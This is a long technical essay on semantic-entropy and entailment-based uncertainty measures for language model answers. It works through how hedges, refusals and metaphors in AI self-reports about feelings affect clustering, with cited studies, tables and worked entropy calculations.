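Extra detail can inflate the score even when the question has one short answer. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used semantic entropy to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one, and published a log of the problems they ran into. Almost all the sampled answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" named Canberra, but several added an invented history, made-up statistics or the wrong region. A plain "Canberra" doesn't entail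 any of that, so the strict rule separated the answers, and the entropy rose to the top of its scale.

The judge was right that the embellished answers differ in meaning. Since the details were fabricated, a high score would have been a fair warning about the text as a whole, and wrong only as a measure of whether the model was sure of the capital. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) objects to the strict rule for the same reason and proposes averaging the similarity of the answers' embeddings, so that an additional correct detail raises the uncertainty score only slightly. For self-reports, this would bring back the weakness that Balani and Panda acknowledge, since embeddings don't distinguish a change of stance from a paraphrase very well.

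Pishehvar and colleagues instead used a program to shorten each answer before clustering, keeping only the final number of a calculation or the last sentence of a text. Obeso and colleagues did much the same for mathematics, using a language model to pick out the final result. Extraction has an advantage over telling the model to be brief, because the model has already finished its answer. When Pishehvar and colleagues told their models to give just the final number of a sum, the larger model lost most of its lead over the smaller one, since it could no longer write out the steps. Šekrst's instruction to answer in one word similarly changed the answers about consciousness.

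Taking the last sentence would be a bad choice for self-reports, because a chatbot may finish by asking what the user thinks, and the procedure would then compare those questions. A language model could instead summarise each answer in a sentence, but what the summary keeps would depend on the prompt. If it keeps only the verdict, "Not in the human sense, no" becomes "No", and the ten invented answers about feelings get about half the score they can reach with their qualifications kept. Extraction is still worth doing if the researcher publishes the prompt and checks a good number of the summaries against the originals, because it removes library comparisons and other ornament.

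According to the same log, Pishehvar and colleagues wrapped each short answer in a template of the form "Question: ... Answer: ..." to help DeBERTa, the judge. The entailment probabilities fell, even for answers with nearly the same wording, and the entropy rose. They turned the template off and attribute the problem to DeBERTa's training data, which contains ordinary sentences and nothing formatted like the template.

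OATML and Kuhn and colleagues also gave DeBERTa the question, but they simply joined it to the answer, and their results were good. The log doesn't give figures for the drop, so it is hard to know how general the problem is. An easy test is to give the judge two copies of the same answer. If it doesn't find entailment, the template is causing the failure. Self-reports such as "Probably not" can't be judged without the question, but rewriting the answer as a full sentence, "I probably don't have feelings", keeps the context without a template.

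### One self-report, claim by claim

Suppose a model is asked what its work is like and answers: "I notice something like curiosity when a problem is new. Long arithmetic is tedious for me. None of this carries over to my next conversation." The table shows OATML's procedure applied to these three claims, with two questions per claim instead of six. Each score covers the three new answers plus the original claim, sorted by the relaxed rule.

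| Claim | Generated question | Three new answers | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity about new problems | What do you notice when a problem is new? | Curiosity; curiosity; curiosity | 0 |
| | How do you respond to new problems? | With curiosity; step by step; one step at a time | 0.693 |
| Long arithmetic is tedious | Which tasks are tedious for you? | Long arithmetic; fixing punctuation; copying tables | 1.040 |
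| | What is long arithmetic like for you? | Tedious; tedious; tedious | 0 |
| Nothing carries over | What remains of this in your next conversation? | Nothing; nothing; nothing | 0 |
| | How long do these states last? | One conversation; one conversation; one conversation | 0 |

The averages are 0.347 for curiosity, 0.520 for tedium and 0 for carrying nothing over. In a biography, these scores would make the claim about tedium the most doubtful. Here, neither of the high scores is evidence against its claim. For curiosity, the answer "step by step" describes a method, but the claim was about a feeling. For tedium, the answers differ but are compatible, because long arithmetic, punctuation and tables can all be tedious, just as Katherine Ryan can have several professions.

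The zeros are no more reliable, because the questions may have produced them. "Which tasks are tedious for you?" presupposes that some are. The neutral version, "Are any tasks tedious for you?", is a yes-no question, which OATML's prompt rules out. That rule is harmless for biographies, because everyone has a birthplace, but a model may not find any task tedious. Denials are also hard to test. To test "I don't have feelings" without a yes-no question, one might ask "What do you lack that people have?", and a model could reasonably answer "a body" or "a childhood" instead of feelings.

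The rest of the prompt biases the answer in the same direction. It includes the text so far, so before the model answers a question about arithmetic, it has already read that it notices something like curiosity, and the easiest continuation is one consistent with that report. Because the answer must be a word or two, "something like curiosity" is also shortened to "curiosity", a stronger claim than the one being tested. A researcher could fix much of this by allowing yes-no questions, leaving out the earlier text and accepting "none" or "I can't tell" as answers.

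Studying one report this way would still require many new answers, since six questions with three answers each make 18 per claim, or 54 for these three sentences. These answers show how firmly the model keeps to its claims under questioning, but not whether it would have mentioned arithmetic at all in a fresh conversation. Researchers remain interested in questioning, and *IUQ* (2026) combines agreement between samples with a measure of how faithful the model is to its own text.

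### Checking the claims against other samples

The best method overall in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison samples several full answers to the original question, splits one of them into claims, and has the judge estimate the probability that each of the other answers entails each claim. A claim's score is the average of these probabilities. The method uses no generated questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 and was never more than about 0.01 below the best method's. On every model and dataset, it beat the variant that only checks whether the other answers contradict the claim.

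For self-reports, this removes the leading questions, since the model sees only the original one. But the choice between entailment and contradiction needs more care. Suppose we check the claim that the model finds long arithmetic tedious against nine other samples. Two call long arithmetic tedious, six don't mention arithmetic, and one denies finding anything tedious. The claim's support is 2 in 9, or 0.22, if we count only the answers that entail it, but 8 in 9, or 0.89, if we count every answer that doesn't contradict it.

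For factual claims, it makes sense to count a claim's absence from other samples against it, because a made-up detail tends to appear only once. In a self-report, absence may only mean that the model wrote about something else, which was the original problem with resampling sentences. The AUROC figures don't show whether absence should count against a self-report, because Bouchard and colleagues left subjective claims out of their claim-level evaluation on the grounds that nobody can verify them. It seems better to publish the three counts separately, so that a reader can see that two samples support the claim about arithmetic, one conflicts with it, and six don't mention it.

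## Hedged answers and refusals: an audit of where clustering fails

Entailment judges have trouble when a language model responds to a trivia question by refusing to guess or by starting with "I am not sure, but...". Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) checked a set of meaning clusters in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* and found that most of the errors involved such answers. This is a small problem for trivia, since most answers name a person, a place or a date. It could be a large one for questions about feelings, because hedged answers and refusals may make up most of the responses.

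### The audit

Lamb and colleagues mainly study how sampling temperature affects the confidence estimated from the clusters. To check the clusters, they drew 100 random questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, and had Llama 3.1 8B answer each ten times. They then sorted the answers by the strict rule, using DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge, a larger version of the classifier that Kuhn and colleagues used.

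Claude 4.5 first judged whether the answers in each cluster had the same meaning and whether different clusters differed in meaning. Lamb and colleagues then checked Claude's verdicts by hand. They report an accuracy of 94 percent. Most of the other 6 percent were wrong splits, in which DeBERTa had separated answers that conveyed the same lack of information, often in wordy refusals or in remarks like "I am not sure, but...".

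The paper doesn't state whether the 94 percent refers to questions, clusters or single answers. If it refers to questions, DeBERTa failed on 6 of 100, and a 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate is roughly 3 to 12 percent. The unit matters because putting one of ten equivalent answers in the wrong cluster affects 10 percent of the answers but 20 percent of the pairs (9 of 45). *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* reports three agreement measures, and the one that counts pairs came to 80 to 89 percent. The human reviewers in Lamb and colleagues' audit saw Claude's verdicts before giving their own, so their approval is weaker evidence than independent labels.

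### Why the error rate may be higher for self-reports

Lamb and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 questions drew refusals or expressions of doubt. If 12 did, and all six errors were among them, DeBERTa failed on half of those questions. If 30 did, it failed on a fifth. In a study of self-reports where every question drew such answers, the error rate might therefore be 20 or 50 percent instead of 6.

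This inference is drawn from trivia, uses invented numbers, and could be too pessimistic. A model that has learned a stock answer about its feelings may repeat it almost word for word, and DeBERTa would easily group the copies. Wordy refusals probably split into separate clusters because each one adds different details, such as what the model can't access.

On trivia, this kind of error does little harm. If the judge puts ten refusals into ten clusters, the score rises to 2.303 nats and flags a question that the model can't answer, which is what the researcher wanted to know. On a question about feelings, the same error makes a model that professes ignorance every time look as if it gave ten different reports. (OATML's refusal rule has this effect by design.)

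The auditors' standard would also have to change. For a trivia question, it is reasonable to treat "I can't help with that" and "I am not sure, but it may be 1998" as the same failure to answer. Compare three replies to "Do you have feelings?":

- "I can't discuss my feelings."
- "I can't tell whether I have feelings."
- "I am not sure, but I doubt it."

The first declines to answer, the second reports ignorance, and the third is a hedged denial. A judge is right to put them in three clusters, though by the trivia audit's standard two of the splits might be wrong.

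### What a hedge does to entailment

Some results from linguistics and logic about words like "probably" and "might" apply directly to hedged answers. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, take "probably p" to mean that p has a probability of at least one half. On this account "must p" entails "probably p", which entails "might p", and none of these entailments holds in reverse. By the same reasoning, "I have no feelings" entails "I probably have no feelings", because anyone who accepts the first has to give it a high probability. The second does not entail the first, so the strict rule puts them in different clusters.

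In logic, a flat denial entails a hedged one, but an ordinary listener may reject even that inference, because people who say "probably" usually convey that they aren't certain. Sbardolini (2021), in *Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty*, uses game theory to explain why speakers hedge, and finds that revealing uncertainty can help two people coordinate their plans. If "probably" means "probably, and not certainly", the flat denial no longer entails the hedged one. NLI labels record what typical readers infer, so a judge trained on them could either accept or reject the entailment.

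"I might have feelings" and "I might not have feelings" can both be true. On the standard account that Sbardolini uses, "might p" is true if p is compatible with what someone knows or believes, and both sentences meet that condition when the speaker is undecided. "I can't possibly have feelings" does contradict "I might have feelings". A judge that relies on the word "not" could easily mislabel the first pair as a contradiction.

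"I might have feelings" and "I might not have feelings" still don't mean the same thing. Sbardolini notes that "It might be raining" goes naturally with "Let's stay in" and much less naturally with "Let's go out", so it works almost like a weak assertion that it is raining. Similarly, "I might have feelings" leans towards yes and "I might not have feelings" towards no. It seems right to put them in separate clusters, as long as nobody takes the resulting entropy to mean that one of them must be false.

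"I don't know whether I have feelings" is a statement about the speaker's knowledge. It can be true whether or not the speaker has feelings, so it neither entails nor contradicts "I have no feelings". But a speaker who flatly denies having feelings implies that it knows, so two samples with these answers conflict over what the model knows about itself. A judge could reasonably label the pair as neutral or as a contradiction, depending on whether it considers only what the answers state or also what they imply.

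Some hedges are ambiguous even before they are compared for entailment. "I may not describe myself as having feelings" could mean that the model might not do so or that it isn't allowed to. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026), the language model RoBERTa identified the sense of "may" correctly in every test sentence when given the surrounding context, and in 86 percent without it. This is a reason to give the judge the whole answer, even when only one sentence is being compared.

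Different hedges can also express the same thing. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists "it is possible that", "there's a chance", "might" and "might have been" as expressions of a single kind of possibility. A good judge should merge self-reports that differ only in which of the first three they use. It should be more careful with "might have been", since "I might have been curious" is about an earlier moment and "I might be curious" is about the present.

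### Ten hedged answers

Suppose that a model answers "Do you have feelings?" ten times, with four answers "I have no feelings", three "I probably have no feelings" and three "I am not sure whether I have feelings". No two of these wordings entail each other in both directions. The strict rule therefore gives clusters of four, three and three, and the discrete semantic entropy is

0.4 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 1.089 nats

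Under the relaxed rule, where one-way entailment can be enough to group two answers, the score depends on how the judge interprets "probably". If it interprets the word as logicians do, the flat denial entails the hedged one, so the two wordings share a cluster of seven answers and the entropy is 0.611.

If the judge instead takes "probably" to mean "probably, but not certainly", that entailment fails but another holds. A speaker who thinks something is probable but not certain isn't sure of it, so "I probably have no feelings" entails "I am not sure whether I have feelings". These six answers now share a cluster, the four flat denials form another, and the entropy is 0.673.

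The two readings are incompatible, but a judge compares one pair at a time and may well use the first reading for one pair and the second for another. The score then depends on the order of the answers. If a "probably" answer comes first, the flat denials join its cluster because they entail that answer, the "not sure" answers join because that answer entails them, and the entropy is 0. In a random order, this happens 30% of the time.

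| Rule and reading of "probably" | Clusters | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, either reading | 4, 3, 3 | 1.089 |
| Relaxed rule, "at least probably" | 7, 3 | 0.611 |
| Relaxed rule, "probably, and not certainly" | 4, 6 | 0.673 |
| Relaxed rule, both readings, a "probably" answer first | 10 | 0 |

The strict rule gives the same score under both readings, which is an advantage for hedged answers. But it still needs a judge that does not infer "I have no feelings" from "I probably have no feelings". If the judge accepts that inference as well as the valid one, the strict rule merges seven answers too, and the score drops to 0.611.

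### How well judges handle "probably" and "might"

Hasan and colleagues tested this kind of inference on 29 language models with 14,320 short prompts. One prompt states that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asks whether he might be there. The correct answer is yes. Another asks whether it is then certain that he will be there, and the correct answer is no. The prompts cover ten valid inference patterns and three invalid ones, and ask about each in several wordings, with and without negation.

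Many models preferred one answer regardless of the question. To detect this, Hasan and colleagues compute a model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is correct and on those where "no" is correct, and take the lower of the two. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675.

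This result overstates how badly entailment judges perform, because half of the conditions use negated questions such as "Is it false that...?", which no one needs to ask a judge. The table therefore shows five of the models' results on questions without negation.

| Model | Valid inferences accepted | Invalid inferences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% |
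| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% |

Gemma did well enough to serve as a judge, at least on simple sentences about parties and meetings. Sonnet accepted about a third of the invalid inferences, so as a judge it might merge flat and hedged denials even under the strict rule. GPT-5.4-mini rejected about a third of the valid inferences, so under the relaxed rule it would fail to merge some answers that belong together.

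These percentages combine several patterns, so Sonnet's figure doesn't show how often it turned "probably" into "certainly". The invalid patterns include, for example, inferring "probably both A and B" from "probably A" and "probably B", which people also find tempting. The ten valid and three invalid patterns are still a more demanding test of a judge than trivia, where most answers contain no hedge.

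The wording of a question matters most when it includes a negation. The five wordings without a negation produced accuracies between 67.6 and 71.4 percent across all the models, but "Does it not follow that...?" lowered accuracy to 29.2 percent. Hasan and colleagues suggest that "not" in a question can sound like a request for agreement. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the models had to answer at once.

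Reasoning before answering would probably help. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024), an earlier test of 29 models, found that it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 80 to 89 percent. Those models are old now, but some of their mistakes are worth checking for in newer ones. The models generally recognised that "might not" is equivalent to "not must", but almost all wrongly accepted the step from "the envelope might be upstairs and it might be under a bed" to "it might be upstairs under a bed".

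A judge that makes this mistake could confuse two different self-reports. In one, the model writes that its report may express a feeling and may be mere imitation, meaning that it can't tell which. In the other, it writes that the report may be both at once. Holliday and colleagues also asked leading models three related questions in one conversation and found that the consistency of the answers depended heavily on the order of the questions. Using a separate prompt for every pair of answers at least rules out this order effect.

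Neither test included DeBERTa, the judge in Lamb and colleagues' audit. Anyone who wants to use it on hedged self-reports can quickly check how it classifies them by running it in both directions on a few dozen pairs such as "I have no feelings" and "I probably have no feelings".

### Whether hedge words track confidence

Even if a judge reads every hedge correctly, separating "probably" from "perhaps" is of little use if the model chooses between them at random. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested how much the choice reveals about the model's confidence. They had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each sentence, they sampled further answers to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the sentence as the model's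 internal confidence. A hedge's confidence value is the average internal confidence over all sentences that contain it.

This method doesn't assume that a model uses "perhaps" as people do. If a model used "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain, the word would still be informative.

A model's different hedges were hard to tell apart by their confidence values. Within a dataset, these values typically varied by only 8 to 29 percent of their average, although confidence in single sentences ranged over nearly the whole scale. The value of the same hedge also shifted between datasets. When Liu and Cohan used values from one dataset to predict confidence in another, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset. For several models, the values were higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" went with more agreement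 on an easy topic than on a hard one.

For most models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is informative about confidence, but the particular hedge adds little. Liu and Cohan found that most models ranked hedges similarly from one dataset to the next, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more, where 1 means the same order. However, they had counted the absence of a hedge as a hedge of its own. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though it stayed at about 0.78 for the small Qwen3 1.7B.

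Liu and Cohan gave four models a prompt saying that the models had privileged access to their own uncertainty, and the confidence values of different hedges moved even closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, their variation fell from 29 to 13 percent of the average. A researcher who opens an interview by asking the model to attend closely to its own states may get more hedges without getting more informative ones.

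Confidence stated as a number has a similar weakness. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, had a Qwen model answer 1,500 factual questions and state the probability that each answer was right. Nearly all the stated probabilities were close to certainty, and they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.559. The share of 16 sampled answers that agreed had an AUROC of 0.825.

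All of this evidence comes from questions with checkable answers. Hedges in self-reports may work differently, and probably worse, since training may have taught a chatbot to sound modest about its feelings regardless of its internal state. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that earlier research on hedges doesn't distinguish performed hesitancy from genuine hesitancy. It is also doubtful that agreement between samples measures confidence at all for questions about inner states. Matta and colleagues point out that this is an assumption even for factual questions, because the randomness comes from the sampling procedure.

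### Keeping the hedge or coding it separately

A researcher can treat the hedge as part of an answer's meaning, as the strict rule does. The best argument for this is that doubt may be the main content of a self-report. If a model's answer changes from a flat denial of feelings in one conversation to uncertainty in the next, a score that ignored the change would miss something people care about. With the strict rule, the researcher also doesn't have to decide in advance which differences count.

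But small differences between hedges then inflate the score. "Probably", "most likely" and "I doubt it" can end up in three clusters, although Liu and Cohan's results suggest that a model's choice among them means little. The score also depends on how well the judge handles inferences that many models get wrong.

The alternative is to record the claim and its strength separately. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, do this for moral verdicts. They gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from an internet forum and sorted each verdict into one of five categories, such as "narrator at fault" or "no verdict". They measured uncertainty as the entropy over these categories, ignoring the explanation's tone. They scored tone separately by subtracting the number of words like "perhaps" from the number of words like "clearly" and dividing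 by the explanation's length.

Their word count wouldn't suit short self-reports. "Perhaps I have no feelings" gets −20 per 100 words because it has only five words, while the same "perhaps" in a 100-word answer gets −1. The count would also treat "I am certainly not sure" as confident. A language model can do better by reading the whole sentence. Liu and Cohan used one to pick out hedges. On 300 samples they had labelled by hand, it found all the hedges, and about 97 percent of those it marked were correct.

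The ten hedged answers show how separate coding works. Seven of them deny having feelings and three are undecided, so the entropy of the claims is 0.611. Among the seven denials, four are flat and three are hedged, which gives an entropy of 0.683. Because the difference in strength affects only seven of the ten answers, it counts for 0.7 × 0.683 = 0.478. The two parts add up to the strict rule's score:

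1.089 = 0.611 (claim) + 0.478 (strength, given the claim)

This holds for any set of answers, as long as each cluster corresponds to one combination of claim and strength. Separate coding therefore loses no information, and a reader who prefers to treat hedges as part of the meaning can add the two numbers. A reader can't tell from 1.089 alone whether the answers differed in what they claimed about the model's feelings or in how firmly they denied them.

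Recording the strength of each answer separately also distinguishes a model that always hedges from one that never does, which entropy cannot do. If a model answers "I probably have no feelings" ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0 under either treatment, just as it is for ten flat denials.

Separate coding needs a list of categories, and the choice of list can determine the result. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had GPT-4.1-mini sort free-text advice into their five verdicts, and two people checked 100 of the texts, many of them chosen because they were hard. The two people agreed on 66 percent with five categories and on 89 percent when they decided only whether the narrator was to blame. Finer categories would probably lower agreement on self-reports too.

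Some hedges are also hard to separate from the claim. "Probably" changes only a claim's strength, but "I have something like feelings" may claim a different kind of state, and "not in the human sense" narrows what the model denies. Phrases like the last two seem best coded as part of the claim. Liu and Cohan's evidence supports only about two levels of strength, flat and hedged.

Matta and colleagues exclude outright refusals before they group the answers, which is sensible when the aim is to measure how confident a model is in the answers it does give. With self-reports, however, this step could also remove answers such as "I am not sure whether I have feelings". In the example, that would leave seven denials with a claim entropy of 0, and a model that was undecided three times in ten would appear perfectly consistent. Undecided answers should therefore count as a separate claim, and researchers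 who exclude refusals should report how many they excluded.

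## Metaphorical answers: what entailment tests on figurative language found

A metaphor can make a model's claim unclear, whereas a hedge changes how firmly the model makes it. For example, a model might answer that some conversations feel lighter than others, without making clear what "lighter" means. Several groups have tested whether entailment judges can interpret metaphors, using pairs in which a figurative sentence either does or doesn't entail a literal one.

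### Tests from 2021 and 2022

Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, assembled 613 sentence pairs with metaphors and 600 with similes. In one pair, the statement that a tax cut will "fertilize the economy" entails that it will help the economy. They made the pairs without entailment by replacing the literal word with its opposite. RoBERTa-large, a classifier trained on the same MNLI pairs as the DeBERTa judge, labelled 88.1 percent of the metaphor pairs and 85.5 percent of the simile pairs correctly. It correctly labelled fame that "kindled" someone's ego as entailing that fame increased it. It did worse with unusual images, and didn't label a family "lying like gray slabs of cement" as entailing that the family was unconscious.

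Opposites are easy to spot, so Stowe, Utama and Gurevych (2022), in *IMPLI*, had annotators write false conclusions that keep most of the original words, such as "You must adhere the rules to the wall" for "You must adhere to the rules". RoBERTa-large still rejected 84.0 percent of these for metaphors, but only 34.8 percent for idioms, where it often accepted steps like the one from "The old girl finally kicked the bucket" to "The girl kicked the bucket on the right". Stowe and colleagues found that sentence pairs sharing many words tended to be labeled "entailment" whether or not that was correct. Training on more idioms helped only a little.

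Liu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language*, built a dataset called Fig-QA by asking crowdworkers to write pairs of original metaphors with opposite meanings. For example, if someone's commitment is "as sturdy as oak", she is committed, and if it is as sturdy as plywood, she isn't. The two sentences are nearly identical but need different answers, so shared words don't help. A RoBERTa classifier trained on several NLI collections scored 50.5 percent on Fig-QA with its usual three labels and 66.3 percent when it had to choose between the two interpretations. Ten human volunteers averaged 94.4 percent. RoBERTa reached 90.3 percent after training on Fig-QA, so the standard training data was probably much of the problem. *Entailed Between the Lines* similarly finds that models trained on existing NLI datasets don't generalise well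 to implied entailments.

### Metaphors compared with literal paraphrases

These classifiers are small and old. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) tested seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on the metaphor pairs from all three earlier studies and from two further datasets, FLUTE and Meta4XNLI. Pairs in the first four datasets mostly replace a figurative expression with a literal one, so the two sentences share much of their wording. Meta4XNLI consists of ordinary NLI text in which annotators later marked the metaphors.

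Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri posed the task either as NLI, where the model labelled each pair "entailment" or "other", or as question answering, where it answered yes or no to whether one sentence follows from the other. The best results came from a yes-or-no prompt with examples and an explanation of the steps. They call this chain-of-thought prompting, although they capped replies at five tokens, which left the model no room to write out its reasoning. Small models' results depended heavily on the prompt. On IMPLI, adding the explanation raised Llama 3 8B's score from 60.5 to 82.9 percent.

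To isolate the effect of metaphor, the researchers had another language model, Command R+, rewrite every metaphorical sentence literally, then repeated the tests with the original labels. Accuracy should have risen if metaphor was the difficulty, but with the best prompt it fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of a large model and a dataset. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 72B, the best model overall. Edit distance is the average number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other, so a low value means similar wording.

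| Dataset | Accuracy with metaphors | Accuracy with paraphrases | Edit distance with metaphors | Edit distance with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |

Accuracy was highest on the two datasets with the most similar sentences, and it fell most on those two when the paraphrases made the wording less similar. The paraphrases were also slightly longer. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect performance more than metaphor does.

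The evidence for this is suggestive but not very strong, because overlap was never varied on its own. Some paraphrases also changed the correct answer. One replaced a woman who had been a fashion house's "muse" with one who had worked as its model, which no longer entails that she was its muse. Qwen reasonably rejected the entailment, but this counted as an error because the original label was kept. Overlap also can't explain everything, since Qwen did better on Meta4XNLI than on Fig-QA even though the Meta4XNLI sentences are longer and have far less wording in common.

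Small models did have more trouble with metaphors when they were original. On Fig-QA, the four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer scored 1.5 to 7.3 points higher on the literal paraphrases. A small judge that can handle a familiar metaphor like "drawn to an answer" may therefore fail on one the reporting model has just invented.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and found that their interpretations of metaphors can drift from the intended meaning. For example, calling a computer a turtle means that it is slow, but a model could take it to mean that the computer will last, because turtles live long. The researchers also found that models associate a word with much the same substitutes whether or not they see the sentence around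 it, which may help with familiar metaphors and mislead with new ones. The word "current" could cause this kind of trouble, because in a sentence written by a computer program it could suggest electricity as easily as a river.

All seven models scored between 46 and 52 percent on a multiple-choice check of how well they interpreted metaphors. Models as different as Llama 3.1 8B and o3-mini did about equally well, which is odd and may be partly due to the design of the check.

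### One image with two claims, and one claim with two images

Suppose a researcher asks a model what happens when it settles on an answer, and three of the samples are:

- "It is like a current pulling me towards one answer."
- "It is like a current pulling me from word to word."
- "One option glows brighter than the rest."

The first two share their first seven words but make different claims. One reports a preference for an answer, and the other describes how the writing proceeds. A judge that relies on wording may find entailment between them and wrongly merge them, as it may with opposed answers that share words. The first and third make roughly the same claim but share only the word "one", so the same judge would probably call them neutral and wrongly split them.

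Clustering would then group answers by their images instead of their claims. Entropy would be low if a model used the same image for several different states, and high if it described a single state with a new image each time.

Wrong merges of this kind seem less likely with a large judge. IMPLI has about 280 metaphor pairs whose sentences are worded alike but where the first doesn't entail the second. Qwen2.5 72B made about 33 errors on all 668 metaphor pairs, so it rejected at least 88 percent of those 280, even if every error was among them. Wrong splits are harder to rule out, because these datasets mostly pair a metaphor with a literal sentence and rarely pair two different metaphors for the same thing. A researcher would need to test for wrong splits by writing some pairs of metaphors, such as the current and the glowing option.

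### Three answers about being pulled

The scores also depend on how literally the judge reads an answer. Take three invented answers to the same question:

- "It is like a current pulling me towards one answer."
- "I feel drawn to one answer."
- "Nothing pulls me; I compute probabilities."

Read literally, the first answer compares something to moving water, the second reports a feeling, and the third denies that any force is acting. No answer entails or contradicts another, so all the labels are neutral. Each answer forms its own cluster, and the entropy is ln 3, or 1.099 nats.

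Read figuratively, the first two both report an inclination towards one answer, which the third denies. Whether the first two are equivalent depends on how much the image adds. If "a current" only expresses the inclination colourfully, each entails the other. If it also implies that the pull is strong and hard to resist, the first entails the second but not the reverse, because someone can feel only weakly drawn to an answer.

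| Reading | Current entails drawn | Drawn entails current | Third answer against the others | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | no | no | neutral | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Figurative, image adds nothing | yes | yes | contradiction | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Figurative, a current is stronger | yes | no | contradiction | 1.099 | 0.637 |

The first and third rows have the same score under the strict rule, but the three answers in the first row could all be true together, whereas the last answer in the third row conflicts with the other two.

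The strict rule also requires the judge to infer the metaphor from the literal sentence, which seems to be the harder direction. Liu and colleagues had models choose an interpretation for a metaphor and, separately, a metaphor for an interpretation. GPT-3 Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, scored 65.4 percent on the first task and 58.5 percent on the second. Training narrowed the gap but did not close it. These models are old and chose between only two options, so the gap may be different for a current judge.

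Another figurative reading may be the most important one for self-reports. "A current pulling me" could describe the model's processing without implying any feeling, and mean only that one answer became much more probable than the others. On that reading, it doesn't entail "I feel drawn", if that is meant as a report of experience. It might not conflict with "I compute probabilities" either, since the pull could consist of computing probabilities. Neither an entailment judge nor a human reader can tell from the text which reading the model meant.

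### Replacing clusters with degrees of similarity

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or entirely different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, propose using degrees of similarity instead. Their method puts the similarities of all N answers into an N-by-N matrix K, scaled so that the entries on its diagonal add up to 1. The score is the matrix's von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics:

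KLE = −Tr(K ln K) = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the λᵢ are the matrix's eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so the formula uses them the way semantic entropy uses the shares of the clusters. If all the answers are fully similar, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is 0. If no answer resembles any other, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the entropy is ln N.

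With two answers whose similarity is s, the matrix has 1/2 in both diagonal places and s/2 in the other two. Its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. For s = 0.5 these are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is

−(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.562 nats

Semantic entropy could give these two answers only 0 or 0.693.

The similarities come from an entailment judge, DeBERTa, which labels each pair of answers in both directions. Each label scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral or 0 for contradiction, and the two scores add up to w, which ranges from 0 to 2. A heat kernel then spreads similarity through the sample, so that two answers count as somewhat similar if both resemble a third. A setting t, 0.3 by default, controls how far it spreads. In the basic version, if the sample has only two answers, their similarity is the hyperbolic tangent of t × w.

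| Labels in the two directions | w | Similarity | Kernel language entropy | Semantic entropy, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment | 2 | 0.537 | 0.541 | 0 |
| Entailment, neutral | 1.5 | 0.422 | 0.601 | 0.693 |
| Neutral, neutral | 1 | 0.291 | 0.650 | 0.693 |
| Contradiction, contradiction | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The differences are small for two answers but much larger for ten, and even equivalent answers don't score 0. With the same settings, ten equivalent answers score 0.153, ten that are all neutral towards one another score 1.299, and ten that all contradict one another score 2.303. Semantic entropy gives 2.303 in both of the last two cases. This is an improvement for self-reports, because a model that mentions ten compatible things no longer gets the same score as one that contradicts itself every time.

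Nikitin and colleagues also prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their method. If the matrix has full similarity between answers in the same cluster and zero similarity between answers in different clusters, its nonzero eigenvalues are the clusters' probabilities, so the two scores are equal.

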